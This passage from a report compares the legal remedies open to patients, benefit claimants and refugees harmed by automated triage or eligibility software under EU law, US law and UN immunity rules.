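The agencies in Lebanon that set up appeals for refugees could also suspend the appeals. A right that a court or regulator can enforce is harder to take away. Whether an injured person has such a right depends mostly on where they live and who made the decision, and only partly on whether the software counts as AI.

| Injured person | Whom they can most realistically sue | Main obstacle |
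|---|---|---|
| Patient in the EU | The hospital for negligence, or the software's maker for a defect | Most duties in the AI Act haven't started yet |
| Patient in the US | The hospital and its staff | Proving that the delay caused the harm |
| Citizen refused food support | The public agency | Courts can correct a mistake but rarely a budget cut |
| Refugee dropped by a UN agency | The host government or a partner charity | The agency's immunity |

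### What the AI Act offers a patient in the EU

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as classifying emergency calls, dispatching ambulances and triaging emergency patients. Regulators enforce the Act, mainly through fines. A patient can complain to them, but the Act doesn't give an injured patient a right to compensation.

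If the woman in the invented hospital case lived in the EU and the full rules applied, the supplier would have had to design the software so that staff could understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override it. The hospital, which the Act calls the deployer, would also have duties. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, it must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The wording doesn't mention time, so 90 seconds per patient might be enough.

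The hospital must also tell people when it uses such a system to help make decisions about them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*. A patient who spends a year recovering before seeing a lawyer about suing could find that the hospital has lawfully deleted the logs, unless a medical records law requires the hospital to keep them.

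Some deployers must assess a high-risk AI system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, this duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives healthcare as an example of such a service. The assessment must describe who might suffer harm, how people will oversee the system and how complaints will work. The deployer sends the results to a regulator, so the assessment could be useful evidence in an investigation even if the person affected never sees it.

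Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person has the right to ask the deployer of an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights.

The hospital might reply that the nurse made the decision. Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of" the software's output, but the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. The hospital would have a good argument if the nurse examined the woman and independently arrived at level 3. The woman would have a good argument if the nurse clicked on the recommendation without considering it, but the hospital's log would look the same either way.

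The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 doesn't itself require anyone to reconsider the decision, so the woman would have to use the explanation in a complaint or lawsuit under another law.

### Which date applies to triage software

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

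Triage software can belong to both groups. Under EU medical device law, software that gives doctors or nurses information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a device that an outside body must assess. TriageGO, which predicts critical care from vital signs, would probably qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat such software as a regulated product, so its duties start in August 2028. Software that orders the queue without a clinical assessment would fall under Annex III, and its duties would start earlier, in December 2027.

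This reading is the most likely, but it isn't certain. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe triage devices as "also" high-risk under the product rules, which could mean that they belong to both groups. The 2026 amendment sets the approval procedure for suppliers of devices in both groups, but it doesn't specify which date applies. The guidelines aren't binding, and they leave the final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

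The classification also affects the patient's rights. The impact assessment is compulsory only for systems that are high-risk because of Annex III, so a hospital might not need one for triage software classified as a medical device. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers high-risk systems "listed in Annex III". A patient could argue that emergency triage is on that list whether or not the software is a medical device. This seems the better reading, because the patient needs an explanation either way.

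Systems already in use get more lenient treatment.

| Software | Start date | If the same model was already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit software for public authorities | 2 December 2027 | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Triage software for private hospitals, not a medical device | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
| Triage device for private hospitals | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
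| Triage software for hospitals that count as public authorities | Either date, as above | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

A significant design change ends the exemption for public authorities too. The exemption depends on when the supplier sold or supplied the first unit of a model in the EU. A private hospital could therefore buy an unchanged 2026 model in 2029 without either the hospital or the supplier taking on the new duties. Suppliers and regulators may disagree about whether retraining a model on new patients is a significant design change.

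The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter and formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet, and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act. A patient's request for an explanation under Article 86 in 2026 would therefore probably fail.

### When a score is itself the decision

Data protection law already applies. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, but the person must still have safeguards, normally including human review and a chance to contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for health data.

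A hospital or agency could try to avoid Article 22 by having a person formally approve each result. The Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay debts. A woman refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions.

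The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score nearly always led to a refusal. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the bank would have been responsible for a decision it couldn't explain, because only SCHUFA could explain the score and it would have had no duty to do so. The ruling closes this gap by making SCHUFA answerable too.

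The case concerned a loan, but the reasoning fits triage fairly well. If nurses almost always accept the triage level the software recommends, the recommendation could count as the decision, and the hospital would have to show that one of the exceptions applies. But frequent agreement doesn't prove that nurses rely heavily on the software. In the Swedish ambulance trial, dispatchers often chose the patient with the highest score even when they couldn't see the scores. A court would need to know how often the score changed the decision.

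In a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to an automated decision. A complicated formula isn't enough, but telling someone how different data would have changed the outcome may be, as an agency could do for the family in the ration case. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

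People can also claim compensation for harm, including distress, caused by a breach of the GDPR, but they have to show that the breach harmed them.

### Suing the hospital or the software's maker in the EU

For a physical injury, the woman would usually start with a negligence claim against the hospital under national law, which varies widely between countries. German courts presume that a gross treatment error caused the injury if that kind of error could have caused it. Sweden has an insurance scheme that pays for many avoidable injuries without proof of negligence, so who was to blame matters much less to the patient.

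An injured patient may also have a claim against the software's maker. The EU's Product Liability Directive, which member states have to put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. The patient has to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

Several rules make these claims easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the maker refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. Because the AI Act has been postponed, patients can't yet use a breach of its safety requirements to establish a defect.

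One missed emergency doesn't prove a defect, because people can't reasonably expect triage software to catch every case. The woman would have a stronger case if the software missed torn aortas far more often than nurses did, or treated an empty medical history as a healthy one without warning the nurse. If the hospital chose the 4% cut-off against the maker's advice, the hospital may be at fault. But if a defect and the nurse's mistake both contributed, the maker can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the nurse. This helps with the problem of many hands, because the patient can recover the full amount from one party and leave the responsible parties to divide the cost among themselves.

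The new directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older software falls under a 1985 directive, and it was never entirely clear whether that directive covered software sold on its own. The new directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, including injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a family that wrongly lost a cash benefit couldn't use it to recover the money.

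The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped people suing for negligence. Courts could have ordered companies and public bodies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI, and in some cases could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the software's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People harmed by a hospital's or agency's careless use of sound software therefore still depend on national rules of proof.

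### A patient in the US

In the US, the woman would most likely sue the hospital and its staff for malpractice under state law. She would need to show that the care fell below the professional standard and that this caused her injury. The software's level 3 recommendation would not by itself excuse the nurse, because a court would ask what a reasonable nurse would have done with the same information. The hospital can be liable for its employees' mistakes and, in many states, for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising equipment.

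Causation is often the hardest part. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients with a torn aorta die when treated promptly and 23 die after a two-hour delay. The delay causes 3 of the 23 deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular one is

(23 − 20) / 23 = 13%

Under the traditional rule, a family must show that the delay more likely than not caused the death, so all 23 families would lose. They could win on these figures alone only if the delay had more than doubled the risk of death. Some states let families claim for a "lost chance" instead. The delay reduced the chance of survival from 80% to 77%, so a family whose full loss was worth $1 million might receive 3% of it, or $30,000. The 23 families would then receive $690,000 in total, although full compensation for the three deaths the delay caused would be $3 million.

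A 1986 federal law requires hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, to screen anyone who comes to the emergency department. Patients can sue the hospital under this law. But courts generally find that a hospital has met its duty if it gave the patient the same screening as others with similar symptoms, even if that screening missed the problem. Software that applies the same formula to everyone could therefore help the hospital's defence.

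The outcome of a claim against the software's maker is harder to predict in the United States than in the EU, because product liability there is mostly state law and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product.

### Discriminatory tools and emergency shields in the US

A 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The rule covers paper scales as well as AI, so it would apply to a ventilator score that a doctor adds up by hand. Since May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. A federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October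 2025, but that ruling didn't concern decision tools.

The duty to look for such inputs would have missed one of the best-known failures, software that underestimated how sick Black patients were. It didn't use race as an input, and its bias came from predicting costs. The general ban on discrimination could still apply, but a patient would struggle to enforce it. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that private individuals can't sue over unintentional racial disparities under the civil rights law that Section 1557 relies on for race claims. They can complain to the federal health department instead, but an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent.

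In an emergency, a patient may be unable to sue over even a careless decision. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 bars most lawsuits over the use of drugs, vaccines and devices covered by a federal emergency declaration. It protects the people and organisations that make, distribute or administer these products, unless they commit wilful misconduct. In December 2020 the government added that the Act can also protect withholding a scarce product from one person to give it to another. A hospital that followed an official ventilator plan could rely on this protection, whether software or a doctor ranked the patients.

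The Act's compensation fund pays for serious injuries caused by receiving a covered product, so a patient who died because someone else got the ventilator would probably not qualify. In December 2024 the government extended the COVID-19 declaration to the end of 2029, so this protection from liability has outlasted the emergency that prompted it.

Many states added their own liability protections in 2020. New York's law protected hospitals and care homes unless they were grossly negligent or worse, and decisions that resulted from a shortage of staff or resources didn't count as gross negligence. The state repealed the law in April 2021 after criticism over deaths in care homes, and many other states' protections ended when their declared emergencies did.

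Liability shields serve a good purpose, because doctors who have to choose between two dying patients shouldn't fear a lawsuit from the family of the patient they didn't choose. A narrower shield could protect staff who follow a published plan in good faith while leaving the people who wrote the plan answerable for it.

### A citizen refused public food support

Public agencies are easier to challenge than private organizations because they have to act within the law and usually have to give reasons. In the US, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it set out a more flexible test, under which courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. The Court has never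 settled whether first-time applicants have the same protection, but most lower courts that have considered the question think they do.

Under SNAP, the national food benefit programme, a household can request a hearing within 90 days of a decision, and the state normally has 60 days to hold it and decide. If a household asks before a cut takes effect, it can usually keep its benefits until the decision or until its current approval period ends, though it may have to repay them if it loses. These rules would have protected the family in the ration case.

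A Michigan case shows how people can challenge an automated decision in court. The state compared food aid recipients with a police database and automatically cut off anyone who appeared to have an outstanding warrant for a serious crime. Walter Barry, a disabled man, lost his benefits because somebody else had used his identity. In its notices, the state said little more than that a criminal justice disqualification applied. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the policy violated the SNAP law and that the notices were inadequate. The program only compared records, but the ruling would have been just as useful against a machine-learning model.

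Courts can also examine a formula. Idaho used a statistical budget tool to set how much care disabled adults could receive through Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process. The state couldn't fix this just by offering hearings, because people first needed a sound formula and enough information to contest the result.

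Courts offer much less help when the legislature reduces benefits for everyone. In *Atkins v. Parker* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a cut in food stamps that Congress had ordered, and found that recipients had no constitutional right to individual hearings on whether to make the cut. In the ration case, a hearing could correct the absent son's record, but it couldn't reverse the legislature's decision to lower the cut-off.

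People who win a lawsuit against a state don't always get compensation, because states are immune from many claims for money. Courts more often order states to restore benefits or change the rule. Michigan is a partial exception. Its automated unemployment system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and in 2022 the state's highest court allowed victims to seek damages from the state under the Michigan constitution.

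In the EU, people usually challenge a refusal first within the agency and then in a national court. Annex III of the EU AI Act will add duties for AI used to decide who gets essential public benefits. The European Commission's examples include software that ranks applicants when resources are limited, and software that only flags an application for a person to investigate. An agency therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules just by giving the final decision to a caseworker, though the rules don't apply if the software only translates applications or summarises documents that the caseworker then reads.

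A short formula might not count as AI under the AI Act, but Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated processing of any kind. It would cover a proxy means test that removed a family from a benefits programme without human involvement, even if a clerk could do the calculation by hand. For people who lose benefits because of simple formulas, this older law may be more useful than the AI Act.

A lawsuit can help people who never sue. In the Robodebt case, a court ruling on one debt was followed by refunds for hundreds of thousands of people.

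### A refugee dropped by a UN agency

If a UN agency runs the ration list, the family can't take it to court. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations makes the UN immune from "every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives its immunity. This covers UNHCR, which is part of the UN, and WFP, which the UN runs jointly with its Food and Agriculture Organization. WFP is based in Rome, so the family's lawyer could argue that the AI Act applies to software run from there, but the immunity would still prevent an Italian court from hearing the case.

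There are good reasons for immunity. A government at war with part of its own population could use its courts to seize food or punish an agency for feeding the wrong people. Agencies also work in dozens of countries whose courts might give contradictory orders, and any compensation would come from money donated for food. These are strong arguments against letting any one country's courts control an aid operation, but they don't justify leaving a family with no independent body to appeal to.

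The treaty seems to recognise this. Its Section 29 requires the UN to provide ways of settling disputes "of a private law character", such as claims over contracts or accidents. But the UN largely decides for itself which disputes qualify. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, causing an epidemic that killed nearly 10,000 people, about 5,000 victims asked for compensation. The UN refused to consider their claims, saying this would involve reviewing political and policy matters. A US appeals court ruled in 2016 that the UN was immune even if it had failed to provide another way to settle the dispute. The UN apologised that year for not doing enough and announced a $400 million plan, but raised only a small part of it.

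The UN would probably also treat the choice of a ration formula as a policy matter. The people in Gaza whose data was accessed by intruders might have a better argument, because careless handling of personal data looks more like an ordinary private wrong. But they too would need the UN to accept their claim.

European judges have sometimes been more demanding. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights held that whether people have a reasonable alternative way to protect their rights is an important factor in deciding if an international organisation's immunity is acceptable. But in 2013 it upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, who had no such alternative. Governments can also change their position, as the US Justice Department did in April 2025 when it told a New York court that UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, wasn't immune.

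The family may be able to sue a partner charity instead. These charities usually have no immunity, so if the clerk who recorded the absent son worked for one, the family could claim that the charity had been careless. The charity might reply that it had no legal duty to the family, or that the agency decided what to do with the data.

People may also be able to sue the host government when it helped design the policy, as Kenya's did for the categories in Kakuma. Kenya's constitution guarantees everyone fair administrative action, including written reasons for harmful decisions, and the right to be free from hunger. Its High Court has ruled in refugees' favor before, when it stopped the government from closing the Dadaab camps in 2017. But even if a court ordered the government to reconsider a family's category, it couldn't force WFP to hand out food.

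That leaves the agency's own complaint system, through which a family can ask for a review, request access to its data or report corruption to the agency's inspectors. A review can restore food faster than any court could, though WFP's complaint channels have rarely worked as real appeals. None of these channels gives the family an independent judge who can order the agency to pay compensation.

UN agencies already accept independent judges for their own staff. An employee whom WFP dismisses can take the case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which can order compensation. A family that WFP drops from a ration list has no equivalent tribunal. The World Bank offers a more modest model. Since 1993, people who say a Bank project has harmed them have been able to complain to its Inspection Panel, which reports to the Bank's board instead of its managers. The panel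 can't award compensation, but a similar body for food aid could require an agency to explain a formula to someone who didn't help choose it.
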